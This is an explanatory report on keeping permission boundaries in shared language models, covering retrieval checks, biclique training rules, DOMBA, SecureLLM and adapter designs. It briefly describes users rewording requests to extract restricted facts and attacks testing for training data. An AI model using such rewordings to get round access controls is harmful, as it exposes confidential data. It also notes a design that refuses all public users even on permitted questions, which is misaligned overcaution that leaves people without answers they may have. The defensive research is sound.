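# Access control for knowledge in language models: keeping permission boundaries when users differ and permissions change

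## What does it mean to control access to what a language model knows?

Access control is the part of computer security that deals with who may read, change or run what. Nearly every shared drive, hospital database and company wiki has some form of it. A large language model is a program that is trained on a very large body of text and produces text in reply to requests. Organisations now connect these models to their internal documents, or train them further on those documents, and let all their staff ask questions. But not all staff may read the same documents, and restricting who can open the pay file achieves little if a chatbot with access to it will summarise it for anyone.

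A made-up company is enough to show the problem. It has four documents and three employees:

| | Pay policy | Budget | Handbook | Design file |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Ben | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Chao | no | no | yes | yes |

The company wants one assistant for all three of them. Ben's permission boundary is the line between what he may learn from that assistant and what he may not, and Chao's boundary is different.

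### Who is asking, and what that person may learn

The system must first establish that it is dealing with Ben. This step is authentication, which the *Glossary* of digital identity terms from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines as proving control of something tied to an account, such as a password or a cryptographic key. Authorisation is the separate decision about what Ben may see, and a system can get it wrong even when it has identified him correctly.

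Research on language models mostly takes authentication as given. *Permissioned LLMs* (Jayaraman, Marathe and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the model sits inside a larger system that checks the user's credentials, looks up what the user may access, attaches the result to every query and never lets the user edit it. This seems reasonable, because authentication is an old problem and the difficulties specific to language models arise after it.

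The simplest record of who may see what is an access control list (ACL), which names the people or groups who may read a given document. Each column of the table is an ACL, and the budget's reads "Ana, Ben". ACLs become hard to maintain as people and documents multiply, and they go out of date. Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues (2014) point out in NIST's *Guide to ABAC Definition and Considerations* that once an owner puts someone on a list, the decision stands until somebody revisits it. People who change jobs accumulate access they no longer need, because organisations tend to forget to withdraw permissions, a step called revocation.

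Role-based access control puts a layer in between: the organisation grants permissions to roles, such as nurse or auditor, and assigns people to roles. NIST traces the formal model to a 1992 paper by David Ferraiolo and Richard Kuhn. Zhong, Lentz and colleagues (2025), in *HoneyBee*, a system for searching documents under access restrictions, write the documents open to a user $u$ as a union over that user's roles:

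$$acc(u) = \bigcup_{r \in roles(u)} docs(r)$$

Someone with two roles can read whatever either role can read. Zhong and colleagues add that a large organisation typically has tens to hundreds of roles and tens of thousands of users, and that the roles stay fairly stable while people constantly move between them. If that's right, access control should plan mainly for people changing roles. A method that requires retraining the model whenever someone moves department would require it constantly.

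Roles get clumsy when a decision depends on several conditions. NIST gives the example of medical records that a user may open only in certain places and only after recent privacy training. Each such combination needs a new role, and soon there are too many. Attribute-based access control (the "ABAC" in the guide's title) avoids this by evaluating facts about the user, the document and the circumstances when the user makes a request. If a fact about the user changes, the next decision reflects it without anyone editing a list.

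One of those facts is the user's clearance, which here means the set of information categories the user may see, shown as a row in the table. Government clearance levels also fit this definition if "secret" counts as a set that includes everything below it. The last term, security domain, comes from Jayaraman and colleagues and means a collection of records that all require the same credentials, such as all the files with the same group on their ACLs. Our company has four security domains because no two columns of the table match. If it added a travel policy that everyone could see, the policy would belong to the handbook's domain, and there would still be four.

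### Weights, input and memory

Saying that a language model "knows" the pay policy means only that it can state the policy's contents. Such a statement can come from three places, and an access rule works differently in each.

The weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they are all that remains of the training text. *SudoLM* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a method for restricting what a model will tell some of its users, defines parametric knowledge as the knowledge a model memorises implicitly during pretraining and fine-tuning. Pretraining is the long first stage on general text, mostly public. Fine-tuning is a shorter stage on chosen material, which might be a company's own files. The weights contain no file or other object corresponding to the pay policy, so there is nothing to attach an ACL to, and a model trained on the policy may disclose its contents in paraphrase as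 well as word for word.

Access is easier to control when the knowledge is in documents added to the model's input. In retrieval, ordinary software searches a collection when a request arrives and gives the model the passages it finds along with the question. The pay policy is still a file with an owner and a list of readers, so the software can check the list before it loads anything. Pay data can also reach the conversation through a payroll query that the model runs. *Chain-of-Authorization* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which trains a model to write out a permission check before it answers, gives the tools a model can call their own permission labels, separate from those on documents.

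Stored memory consists of notes that an assistant writes during one conversation and reads back in a later one. *GateMem* (2026) observes that most tests of such memory treat it as one person's private store. The paper instead tests whether memory shared by several people is useful to those entitled to it, closed to others, and really gone after a deletion request. It is not obvious which access control list (ACL) should apply to a note. For example, if Ana discusses a raise with the assistant, its note may repeat a line of the pay policy that Ben is not allowed to see, but the note is separate from the policy document and does not automatically have the same ACL.

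According to the survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (March 2026), multi-agent systems either share all memory or give each agent an isolated store. The survey calls access control lists for memories "a natural but unexplored solution", which slightly overstates the gap. *AIM* (2026), a memory system for multiple agents and users, cites a 2025 design by Rezazadeh and colleagues that already had private and shared stores with mapped permissions. AIM itself restricts access at retrieval, so only the owner of a private memory can reach it.

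The same fact can be in all three places at once. Removing Ana from the pay policy's ACL stops her from getting the policy through retrieval, but it doesn't change the weights or the notes.

### Company secrets and restricted subjects

Access control for language models can refer to two different aims. One is to keep an organisation's own documents from some of its users. The other is to withhold a subject, such as medicine, that the model learned in pretraining.

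Liu and colleagues pursue both in one paper. In one experiment, their model answers medical questions only for users who supply a secret key. The aim is for a licensed clinician to get a full answer about prescription drugs while a member of the public gets a refusal. In the other, the model's owner marks particular private information as restricted. Both experiments use the same training method, but the problems differ. A company document has an owner, a list of readers and a date it entered the system, and the company can decide never to train on it. Medical knowledge has no list of readers and is spread through the pretraining text, and someone has to decide whether a question about coffee and sleep counts as medical.

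The aims can even require opposite behaviour. In *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control*, a position paper from Microsoft, Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues (2025) aim to protect only company data. They treat a publicly pretrained model as safe for everybody, and fall back on it when no specially trained model suits all the people in a conversation. If the aim were to withhold medical knowledge, falling back on the public model would leak it.

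This matters for reading the experiments because researchers often test the first aim with data suited to the second. Jayaraman and colleagues motivate their work with government clearances and clinic staff, but test it on five public datasets that stand in for an organisation's separate data stores. One is WMDP, a set of questions on hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Li and colleagues openly mix the two kinds of data. They label WMDP (3 labels) and MMLU, a general knowledge test (57), by subject, and two reading-comprehension sets, SQuAD (100) and COVID-QA (1,234), by document title.

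When permissions are assigned by subject, some of the restricted material is already in the model before the experiment starts. In Li and colleagues' results, the open model Llama 3.1 8B, with no extra training, correctly answers 48% of the WMDP questions and 62% of the MMLU questions, on multiple-choice tests where guessing would score about 25%. They criticise Permissioned LLMs because unauthorised users still get many answers right, but in their set-up a user without permissions gets that same base model. This is acceptable under Jayaraman and colleagues' definition, which counts a response as proper if it draws only on the weights tied to the user's own domains and weights that belong to no domain. Both papers are consistent, but they differ on what the boundary is for, and a single accuracy figure can't settle that.

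### The subset rule

Either aim needs a policy, and the policy fits on one line. Attach permission labels to everything an answer draws on, and answer only if the user holds all of them:

$$C_{req} \subseteq C_u$$

Here $C_u$ is the user's set of permissions and $C_{req}$ is the set the answer requires. Li and colleagues define $C_{req}$ as the union of the labels on the knowledge the question needs, on the documents supplied and on the tools involved. An answer that combines the budget with the design file requires both permissions, so Ben may have it but Ana and Chao may not.

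(ACLs and labels combine in opposite ways, which can confuse. Being any one of the people on an ACL is enough to read the document, whereas a user needs every label in $C_{req}$. The two agree if each document gets a label of its own and everyone on its ACL receives that label.)

Li and colleagues distinguish three situations. In matched authorisation, the user has every permission the request needs. In mismatched authorisation, the user has valid permissions but not the ones this request needs, like Ben asking for the pay policy. In public authorisation, the user has no special permissions, like a visitor to the company's website. Under the rule, Ben and the visitor get the same refusal on pay, but Ben's case is harder to get right because the system has to compare his permissions with his request, whereas it can refuse the visitor just by detecting that credentials are missing. *Permit*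 (2026) raises the related concern that, where there are many roles and levels, general safety training may produce one cautious behaviour instead of keeping the boundaries separate.

Li and colleagues train their model to refuse every request from a public user. This works in their tests because every question has a permission label. It would be a mistake in an office, where many questions require no permission. The empty set is a subset of any user's permissions, so even a public user should get answers to those questions.

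### Who applies the rule

Under deterministic enforcement, ordinary software, not the model, compares the sets and decides which documents, notes or weights to load for this user. If the pay policy was never in the training data and the software does not load it, no phrasing of Ben's question will produce it. AIM's memory check works this way. Under learned enforcement, the restricted material is within the model's reach, and the organisation relies on training, instructions or some adjustment to the model's internal workings to make the model withhold it. *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the internal workings. Its method shifts the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to an answer, towards a region associated with the user's permissions.

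Bhatt and colleagues argue that access control must be enforced deterministically, because every alternative works only with some probability and an attacker can keep trying. Jayaraman and colleagues are just as strict, writing that "access control is absolute". This standard is hard to dispute for company documents, but the guarantee covers only what the software loads. As Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge, it therefore inherits every mistake in the access control lists.

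The strict position is of little use for a subject learned in pretraining, because the knowledge is already in the weights that everyone shares. Liu and colleagues reject building a separate model for each class of user because the models would take too much work to train and maintain. They also reject putting an outside filter on a general model's answers. Such a model mixes public and restricted material in one reply, so the filter may discard a reply whose public part would have been useful to the user. The remaining option is to train the model itself to control access, which will be only as reliable as training can make it.

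### One question, three right answers

Liu and colleagues' worry about mixed replies also applies to the made-up company. Suppose the pay policy gives engineers a 4% rise next year, the budget sets aside 3% more for salaries overall, and the handbook gives only the month of the annual pay review, April. All three employees ask the assistant what is happening to engineers' pay next year.

| | Right answer | Permission it requires |
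| --- | --- | --- |
| Ana | Engineers get 4% | Pay policy |
| Ben | The salary budget grows by 3% overall | Budget |
| Chao | The pay review is in April | Handbook |

All three answers are true and obey the subset rule, and none is a refusal. The rule has to apply to the answer rather than the question, because a system that labelled the question "pay policy" and restricted it would refuse Ben and Chao, although each may read something relevant. A system that first narrows the documents to those the user may read, and only then writes an answer, gets all three cases right. A single model trained on all four documents, with nothing to separate them, has no such step and may well tell everyone 4%.

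Permissions can change over time, which this report calls non-static authorisation. If Ana leaves the pay team on Friday, the right answer to her question is different on Monday, and the old answer must no longer reach her from the documents, the model's weights or the assistant's notes. Users can also reword a request, which this report calls semantic perturbation. Ben can ask for the engineers' figure as a story, a spreadsheet to complete or a favour for an auditor, and the boundary has to hold for every wording, including those nobody thought to test.

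## Which documents may train a model that several people share?

Suppose the made-up company fine-tunes its assistant on all four documents and gives it to Ana, Ben and Chao. Bhatt and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning gave a model a better grasp of a specialised domain than retrieval did. A fine-tuned model also needs less text in its input, which makes each answer cheaper.

The pay policy's ACL still lists only Ana, and the file server still enforces it. But the server checks the ACL only when someone opens the file, and Ben can instead ask the model, which computes its answers from the same weights for everyone.

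Bhatt and colleagues note that larger models and larger training sets lead to more word-for-word repetition of the training text, but a paraphrase is enough for a leak. "Engineers will do better than most of us next year" may not share a phrase with the pay policy, yet it reveals something Ben isn't cleared to learn. The assistant can produce such a sentence while helping Ben draft an ordinary email, without anyone attacking the model. Some attacks only try to establish whether a particular document was in the training data, which can also be damaging if the document is, for example, a plan for redundancies.

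### Scrubbing, filters and differential privacy

Bhatt and colleagues argue that a company cannot restore the access list by trying to stop leaks from the shared model, whether it cleans the training data, filters the model's answers or changes the training procedure.

Cleaning usually means deleting duplicate passages, which makes memorisation less likely, and removing personal details such as names and account numbers. This doesn't help much with the pay policy. "Engineers get a 4% rise" contains no personal details, but the policy itself is confidential. If the company removes that, it has little reason to train on the document.

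Companies already use filters, called data loss prevention tools, that scan outgoing text for things like card numbers and health records by matching patterns or applying rules about content. But whether an answer may contain "4%" depends on who will read it and where the figure came from. Ana may see the figure, and so may Ben if the model learned it from a newspaper article about pay in the industry, but not if it came from the pay policy. The filter cannot trace an answer back to the training data. It could instead compare each answer with all the files that Ben may not read. This would catch copied sentences, but to catch paraphrases the filter would have to determine whether two different sentences reveal the same fact, and it would sometimes get this wrong.

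The third option is to change how the model learns. Regularisation, a family of techniques that discourage a model from fitting individual examples too closely, would have to be very strong to stop the model absorbing a whole department's information, and then the model would be of little use to the people who are allowed to have that information. Differential privacy is more promising, because it comes with a mathematical guarantee. A randomised training procedure $A$ is $\varepsilon$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in a single record, and any set $S$ of possible trained models,

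$$\Pr[A(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(D') \in S]$$

In words, adding or removing one record can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, which is about 2.7 when $\varepsilon = 1$. If training without a certain record has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a model that states the 4% figure, training with that record could raise the chance to at most about 2.7 in a million.

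The trouble is that the company's secret isn't in one record. Say that 50 files mention the engineers' raise: the policy, its earlier drafts, some minutes and a lot of emails. To compare training with and without all 50, remove them one at a time and apply the bound at each step. The factors multiply:

$$\underbrace{e^{1} \times e^{1} \times \dots \times e^{1}}_{50} = e^{50} \approx 5 \times 10^{21}$$

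So a guarantee of $\varepsilon = 1$ for one record becomes $\varepsilon = 50$ for the group. The one-in-a-million chance could now rise by a factor of $5 \times 10^{21}$, and since no probability exceeds 1, the guarantee no longer limits the risk, though the model won't necessarily leak. To get back to $\varepsilon = 1$ for the whole group this way, the company would need $\varepsilon = 0.02$ for each record, which requires much more noise in training. Bhatt and colleagues conclude that protecting such large groups would degrade the model too much for real use. They add that even for single records, $\varepsilon$ often has to be large for the model to remain useful.

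### A rule for the whole model

Bhatt and colleagues therefore go back to the access lists. If a company fine-tunes a public model on a set of documents $D$, then a user $u$ may use the resulting model only if

$$u \in ACL(d) \quad \text{for every } d \in D$$

It is easy to see why this prevents leaks. Someone who may read everything in $D$ could in principle take the public model and do the fine-tuning herself, so the finished model can't tell her anything that she couldn't already have worked out from files open to her. This holds however she words her questions and however much the model memorised. (If several people take part in a conversation, the rule has to hold for all of them.)

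Nobody can tell which training documents a given answer draws on, so the rule applies the subset rule as if every answer drew on all of them. If the pay policy is one of ten thousand training files, Ben can't use the model at all, even to ask about the holiday allowance in the handbook. None of the three employees may use the model from the start of this section, because it was trained on all four documents and none of them may read all four.

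The company therefore has to leave some documents out. Which ones it leaves out depends on who is supposed to use the model but also determines who can use it, so the company has to choose the documents and the users together.

### Bicliques

Bhatt and colleagues turn this choice into a graph problem. Users are on one side of the graph and documents are on the other, and a line connects a user to a document if the user is on its ACL. A "user" can also be a group, such as everyone in the finance department. The graph is bipartite because no line connects two users or two documents.

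The rule allows a set of users to share a model trained on a set of documents if each of those users may read each of those documents, so that a line connects every user in the first set to every document in the second. Graph theorists call such a pair of sets a biclique. The safe ways to train a shared model are therefore exactly the bicliques.

The company's table of permissions has eight "yes" entries, which gives eight lines. These are all the bicliques that can't take another user or document without breaking the rule:

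| Users | Training documents | Permitted pairs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ana | Pay policy, budget, handbook | 3 |
| Ben | Budget, handbook, design file | 3 |
| Ana, Ben | Budget, handbook | 4 |
| Ben, Chao | Handbook, design file | 4 |
| Ana, Ben, Chao | Handbook | 3 |

The last column shows the number of user-document pairs, which is the number of users times the number of documents. Two choices tie for the most, with four pairs each. One gives Ana and Ben a model trained on the budget and the handbook, and the other gives Ben and Chao a model trained on the handbook and the design file. The company could train both, but neither model could answer a question from Ben that needs both the budget and the design file. The pay policy can only be used to train a model restricted to Ana.

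The table also shows the trade-off between what Bhatt and colleagues call entity coverage and document coverage. A model for everybody covers all three users but only one of the four documents. In a real organisation, such a model could learn only from files open to all staff, which may leave out most of what makes fine-tuning worthwhile. A separate model for each user could learn everything that user may read, but Bhatt and colleagues consider this far too expensive. Adapters, which are small sets of extra weights, reduce the cost.

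Counting pairs treats a model for a thousand people that has learned one document as equal to a model for one person that has learned a thousand documents, and a company might reasonably want neither. To avoid both, Bhatt and colleagues set a minimum number of users and of documents. They also suggest giving more weight to important users or documents, but leave that for later work.

### Finding a good biclique

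If an administrator already knows who should use the model, the problem is easy. The software goes through the documents once and keeps those that all of these people may read.

If the administrator has no preference, the software has to find the biclique with the most pairs. This problem is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that is fast on every graph. Trying every group of users works for the made-up company, which has only seven possible groups, but 40 users can form about a trillion. More efficient exact methods exist, but Bhatt and colleagues say they are slow on dense graphs, which are common in companies.

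They use a shortcut instead:

1. Take each distinct ACL in the collection as a candidate group of users.
2. Collect every document that the whole group may read.
3. Add any other user who may also read all of those documents.
4. Discard the results that fall below the minimum sizes, and keep the one with the most permitted pairs.

The made-up company has four distinct ACLs. When the procedure starts from the budget's list (Ana and Ben), it collects the budget and the handbook, which gives four pairs. Starting from the design file's list (Ben and Chao) gives the other set of four. The two remaining lists give three pairs each. The procedure skips a model for Ben alone because no document has an ACL listing only Ben, but this doesn't affect the result here because that model isn't among the best.

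In other cases, the shortcut can miss the best biclique. Suppose that Ben has five files and shares each of them with a different colleague. Each ACL then leads to one file with two readers, so the shortcut finds only two permitted pairs, while the best biclique, Ben alone with all five files, has five pairs. Bhatt and colleagues say that the shortcut is guaranteed to find the maximum if the users in the best biclique match one of the existing ACLs. They expect this to be common in companies, where a small number of groups control access to a very large number of files. That seems right for department folders, but less so for files that people share one at a time. A miss only reduces coverage and can't cause a leak, because whatever the shortcut returns is still a biclique.

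### Copilot Tuning

Bhatt and colleagues report that their initial solution, based on the shortcut above, is part of Microsoft's Copilot Tuning, a product for fine-tuning models on an organisation's own files. In the version that Microsoft documented for its Copilot Studio software, a staff member picks the source files and the security groups that should be able to use the model. The product then leaves out any file that these groups can't read, and suggests other groups that would allow it to include more of the files. Only members of the chosen groups can use the finished model in their assistants.

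In January 2026, Microsoft advised customers in a list of frequently asked questions to treat each fine-tuned model as "a copy of the trained data". This is good advice and follows directly from the rule, but by June Microsoft had rewritten the list and removed it.

It is less clear how strictly the product keeps to the rule after training. Microsoft's administrator's guide, as of May 2026, says that the product takes a snapshot of the selected files and records their ACLs at the time of tuning, and that the owner of a tuned assistant can change who it is shared with at any time. Sharing an assistant trained on the budget with Chao would break the rule, and the guide doesn't describe a check that would stop this. However, Microsoft's overview of the product says that tuned assistants respect the ACLs of their training data and return only what a user is authorised to see. These statements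 can both be true if the product repeats the check whenever the owner changes the sharing settings, but it would be sensible for customers to test this. The guide also warns that data loss prevention policies on the original files don't apply to the snapshot.

The research project behind the product, Microsoft's *FineACL*, also studies attacks that take advantage of badly managed ACLs.

Copilot Tuning has had a limited release that required at least 5,000 Copilot licences per customer. According to a Microsoft notice reposted by itelio as *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, tuning would pause by 20 August 2026, but models that customers had already tuned would keep working. Microsoft planned to preview a new version from September and release it generally from December.

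### DOMBA

The drawback of the absolute rule is that each model learns from less data. *DOMBA* (Segal, Shabtai and Elovici, 2025) gives the example of a model trained on one department's emails, which may not be enough for it to learn how the whole organisation writes. The paper's method, double model balancing (DOMBA), uses all of the documents and is designed to limit what leaks.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, giving every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. DOMBA trains two submodels on different halves of the company's documents and combines their probabilities so that a token can score highly only if both submodels give it a high probability. Ordinary English and the company's usual phrases still score highly because they are common in both halves. A fact that appears in only one half should get a low score.

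The combination has two steps. Let $p_1(t)$ and $p_2(t)$ be the probabilities that the submodels give to token $t$ after the same preceding text. DOMBA first divides each probability by the geometric mean of all the probabilities from that submodel, which gives a relative probability:

$$r_i(t) = \frac{p_i(t)}{\left(\prod_{s} p_i(s)\right)^{1/n}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, and the product runs over all of them. DOMBA then takes the smaller of the two relative probabilities and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

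$$p(t) = \frac{\min(r_1(t),\, r_2(t))}{\sum_{s} \min(r_1(s),\, r_2(s))}$$

Segal and colleagues also test the harmonic mean, $2xy/(x+y)$, in place of the minimum. It is never more than twice the smaller number, so a high value from one submodel isn't enough to get a token chosen. For example, the harmonic mean of 1,000 and 1 is just under 2, whereas their ordinary average is about 500.

To see how this works, suppose that submodel 1 has trained on the pay policy and submodel 2 has not. Someone asks about the engineers' raise, and to keep the arithmetic small there are only four possible next tokens: 2%, 3%, 4% and 5%. The result depends a lot on what submodel 2 would have guessed:

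| | Probability of "4%" | Probability of each other figure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Submodel 1 | 0.97 | 0.01 |
| Submodel 2, if it rates 4% unlikely | 0.01 | 0.33 |
| Combined | 0.07 | 0.31 |
| Submodel 2, if it has no preference | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Combined | 0.51 | 0.16 |

In the first case, DOMBA works as intended and the probability of the true figure falls from 97% to 7%. In the second case, it falls only to 51%, and "4%" is still by far the most likely answer. Taking the minimum stops submodel 1 from raising the probability of "4%", but submodel 1 also gives the other three figures very low probabilities, and the minimum preserves those. Ben could ask the question twenty times and see which figure comes up most often.

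So far, nobody can get the raise from the combined model, including Ana. DOMBA fixes this with a second round of training. For each access level (roughly a security domain), it copies the submodel that wasn't trained on that level's documents and fine-tunes the copy on them. To let Ana use the pay policy, it fine-tunes a copy of submodel 2. Submodel 1 and this copy now both give "4%" a high probability, so the combined model does too, while facts from other access levels are still in only one of the two.

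### What the bound guarantees

Segal and colleagues measure leakage as what they call exposure, a token's relative probability in one model divided by its relative probability in another. In the first case in the table, submodel 1's exposure of "4%" over submodel 2 is about 426. For the combined model, the exposure is 4.5.

They prove that, with the minimum, no token's exposure over either submodel can exceed

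$$\sqrt{MAE}$$

where $MAE$, the mean absolute exposure, is the geometric mean, across the whole vocabulary, of the factor by which the two submodels' relative probabilities differ. With the harmonic mean, the limit is twice as high. If the submodels agree about most tokens, as they should in ordinary prose, $MAE$ is close to 1 and so is the limit. They also prove that no other way of combining the two submodels could guarantee a lower one. The reason is that, whatever the combined model is, its average exposure over the less generous submodel at each token (again a geometric mean) comes out at exactly $\sqrt{MAE}$, so at least one token must reach that level.

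This guarantee holds for any preceding text, including text that an attacker wrote. But the limit changes with the text, and low exposure does not always mean a low chance of revealing the secret. In the example, exposure is lower in the second case (2.4) than in the first (4.5), although the combined model is seven times as likely to give the true figure. This is because exposure measures how much the combined model adds to what the other submodel would have predicted. If the secret is one of a few obvious options, the other submodel already gives it a fair chance, so a small increase can be enough to reveal it. A project's code name is therefore much safer than a percentage or a yes-or-no decision.

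The limit also applies to each token separately, so the factors multiply over a longer phrase. For a secret of five tokens, each with an exposure of 2.4, the combined factor is about 80.

### How well DOMBA did in tests

Organisations don't publish their restricted files, so Segal and colleagues used two stand-in datasets. One had 22,742 reviews of 50 films, with each film as an access level and its cast's names as the secrets. The other had 10,829 recipes for ten kinds of dish, with distinctive ingredients as the secrets. They fine-tuned a small model from 2018 with 117 million parameters, because a recent model would probably have already been trained on text about the films.

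They measured usefulness by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better. For security, one of their tests was an attack that tries to tell real secrets from similar names or ingredients. A score of 0.5 on this test means that the attacker is only guessing. With two passes through the training data, the results were:

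| | Perplexity on permitted text (recipes / films) | Attack score (recipes / films) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One model trained on everything | 15.6 / 41.6 | 0.81 / 0.83 |
| A separate model for each access level | 27.9 / 54.2 | Not tested, secure by design |
| DOMBA | 16.9 / 42.5 | 0.54 / 0.62 |

DOMBA is nearly as useful as the unprotected model and makes the attack much weaker, though the attack still does better than guessing. In another test, the researchers planted a phrase of seven random words 30 times in each access level's training text. For the typical film, the unprotected model rated only about one in 270 million phrases of the same length as more likely than the planted one, compared with nearly one in five for DOMBA. The highest exposure they saw for any token with DOMBA was 4.69, compared with 13 billion when they combined the submodels with an ordinary average.

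These are good results, but the study didn't test attackers who write their own prompts or users with more than one access level, and both matter in an organisation. All three employees at the made-up company have more than one access level, as do probably most employees anywhere. Segal and colleagues suggest that other existing methods could handle such users, but they don't test this.

The biggest gap is that DOMBA protects a secret only if it appears in just one of the two halves, so access levels that share secrets have to go into the same half. This worked in the tests because films mostly have different casts. In a company, the pay policy overlaps with the budget, the budget with the project plans, and the project plans with the design files. If enough documents are linked like this, they can't be split without some secrets appearing in both halves. Segal and colleagues expect most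 organisations to be able to make the split because their documents cover many topics, but they present this as a hypothesis. The hypothesis would be worth testing on a real document collection before anyone relied on the method.

### An absolute rule or a bounded one?

The test results probably overstate how much the absolute rule reduces performance, because each separate model in the table learned from only one access level. Under Bhatt and colleagues' rule, a model for Ben could learn from everything Ben may read, which is usually much more.

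Segal and colleagues also tested the models on kinds of dish that none of them had trained on, where knowing the secrets doesn't help. DOMBA had a perplexity of 25.2, and the separate models had 45.2. Much of the advantage DOMBA gets from the extra data therefore comes from learning how recipes in general are written, and little of it from restricted facts. This fits DOMBA's design, which keeps what the two halves have in common.

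The absolute rule seems clearly better for facts that would do serious damage if they leaked, such as pay, redundancies or a planned merger. These facts often have only a few possible values, which is where DOMBA is weakest. The company can leave documents containing them out of training and let the software retrieve those documents for the people who may read them. DOMBA makes more sense for large amounts of mildly sensitive text, such as routine emails, that a company wants mainly for its style and vocabulary. Even then, the company has to run two models for every answer and make sure that the two halves don't share secrets.

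## Can one model keep separate weights for separate clearances?

Adapters let a company follow Bhatt and colleagues' rule for each clearance without training a full model for each one. Adapters are small sets of extra weights that the company trains on chosen documents while leaving the base model's weights unchanged. Software can switch adapters on or off for each request, so everyone shares the base model but gets only the adapters their clearance allows.

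### How an adapter works

Most of a language model's weights are in large tables of numbers, called matrices. As text passes through the model, each layer multiplies its input $x$ by such a matrix, $W$. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common kind of adapter, keeps $W$ fixed and adds the product of two much thinner matrices:

$$h = Wx + BAx$$

Training changes only $B$ and $A$. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 64, which Jayaraman and colleagues use, $B$ has 64 columns and $A$ has 64 rows, so together they contain about 524,000 numbers, or 3% as many as $W$.

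Leaving out $BAx$ restores the original model exactly. Everything the adapter learned from the pay policy is in $B$ and $A$, so the model can't use it when it runs without them, however the request is worded.

### Activate, Merge and Union

Jayaraman and colleagues' system keeps a map from security domains to adapters. During training, each small batch of examples comes from one domain or permitted group of domains, and the map determines which adapter learns from it. When a user sends a request, the system looks up which domains the user can access and uses the same map to choose the adapters. The paper has three designs, which differ in how they handle a user with access to several domains.

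**Activate** has one adapter per domain and is meant for users with access to only one domain. For a user with access to several, the model runs all the matching adapters and averages their activations. This needs no extra training, but the adapters interfere with each other, and Jayaraman and colleagues report a catastrophic drop in performance beyond two domains.

**Merge** starts with the same adapters and combines their weights into a new adapter for each group of domains that some user can access. The researchers tried several ways to combine them and chose one based on singular value decomposition, which breaks a matrix into its most important components. Merged adapters interfere less, but they still get worse as the number of domains grows.

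**Union** trains a new adapter on the pooled documents for each combination of domains. It performs best but takes the most training. In effect, it applies Bhatt and colleagues' rule to one clearance at a time, because Ben's adapter is trained on everything Ben may read and nothing else.

The made-up company has four security domains and three clearances, so the designs compare as follows:

| | Adapters to train | Adapters made by merging | What Ana's requests use |
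| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Activate | 4 | 0 | Three adapters, averaged |
| Merge | 4 | 3 | One merged adapter |
| Union | 3 | 0 | One adapter trained on her three documents |

Union needs the fewest adapters here, but it has to process eight documents instead of four, including the handbook three times. The number of possible combinations grows quickly as domains are added. Ten domains need ten adapters under Activate and up to $2^{10} - 1 = 1{,}023$ under Union. In that worst case, each domain belongs to 512 combinations, so the company would train on every document 512 times.

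Jayaraman and colleagues expect real organisations to need far fewer adapters. An organisation needs at most one for each combination of clearances that its employees hold, so a company with 200 employees never needs more than 200. But an employee who changes jobs may need a combination that nobody has had before, which requires another training run.

### SecureLLM

It would be better to match Union's performance with only one adapter per domain. *SecureLLM* (Alabdulkareem, Arnold and colleagues, 2024) attempted this a year before Permissioned LLMs. It trains one adapter for each "silo", its term for a store of information with its own permissions, and combines a user's adapters when a request arrives.

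They test this by having a model translate questions into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. A correct query must include the names of tables and columns, which may themselves be secret. The hardest questions require information from two or three databases, although each adapter was trained on only one.

SecureLLM's best method runs the whole model once with each adapter and keeps the highest score from any run for each possible next token. DOMBA keeps the lowest score, to suppress information that only one submodel was trained on. SecureLLM doesn't need to suppress anything, because the user is allowed to use every adapter that the software has loaded. When a query needs a column from the school database, the school adapter should give the right name a high score, while the shop adapter should score no name clearly above the others.

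The researchers used Llama-2-7B, an open model from 2023, and three small databases. They generated 100,000 pairs of questions and queries for each database and each combination, and had ChatGPT paraphrase some of the questions for a harder test. In another version, they replaced the column names with names of animals, so that a model couldn't guess them from the question. They scored each query by the number of edits needed to correct its conditions, divided by the size of the correct version, so 0 is perfect. The averages were:

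| | Generated questions | Paraphrased questions | Animal names |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One adapter trained on all databases and combinations (insecure) | 0.00 | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| One adapter trained on all databases, but no combinations (insecure) | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| SecureLLM | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| PEM Addition | 0.78 | 0.85 | 1.70 |
| LoraHub | 1.88 | 2.06 | 1.76 |

SecureLLM clearly does better than two earlier methods for combining adapters, PEM Addition and LoraHub, but the comparison left out LoraHub's second step, which tunes how much each adapter contributes.

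The comparison with joint training, in the second row, is closer. Alabdulkareem and colleagues write that SecureLLM also outperforms joint training on paraphrased questions, but SecureLLM's average on those questions is slightly worse. In all three versions of the test, SecureLLM did better than joint training on questions that span several databases and worse on questions about a single one.

Joint training is also a weak baseline for questions that span databases, since the jointly trained model's queries returned the right records for at most 3.3% of them in any version of the test. The paper doesn't give this figure for SecureLLM, so it isn't clear how often SecureLLM's queries would work. The test also covers only a user with access to all three databases, so it measures how useful the combined adapters are. The claim of security rests instead on the argument that an adapter can't leak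 anything if the software hasn't loaded it.

### Why adapters interfere

The interference may occur because two adapters change the weights in overlapping directions. If so, a merging method that accounts for direction should do better than a plain average. *PermDoRA* (Sivaramakrishnan, Kombaiah Seetha et al., 2026) compared the two methods on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Llama 3.1 8B with merged adapters for two subjects answered about 0.53% of the questions correctly under either method. This is only weak evidence against the explanation, because the adapters raised accuracy by only about one percentage point even when used alone, which left little knowledge for the merging to preserve.

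Another approach is to use only the adapters relevant to the question. *AC-LoRA* (Lazier et al., 2025) retrieves adapters by similarity and, if it retrieves more than one, weights their responses by similarity score. The paper reports that this matches or beats the best existing ways of mixing adapters on two datasets.

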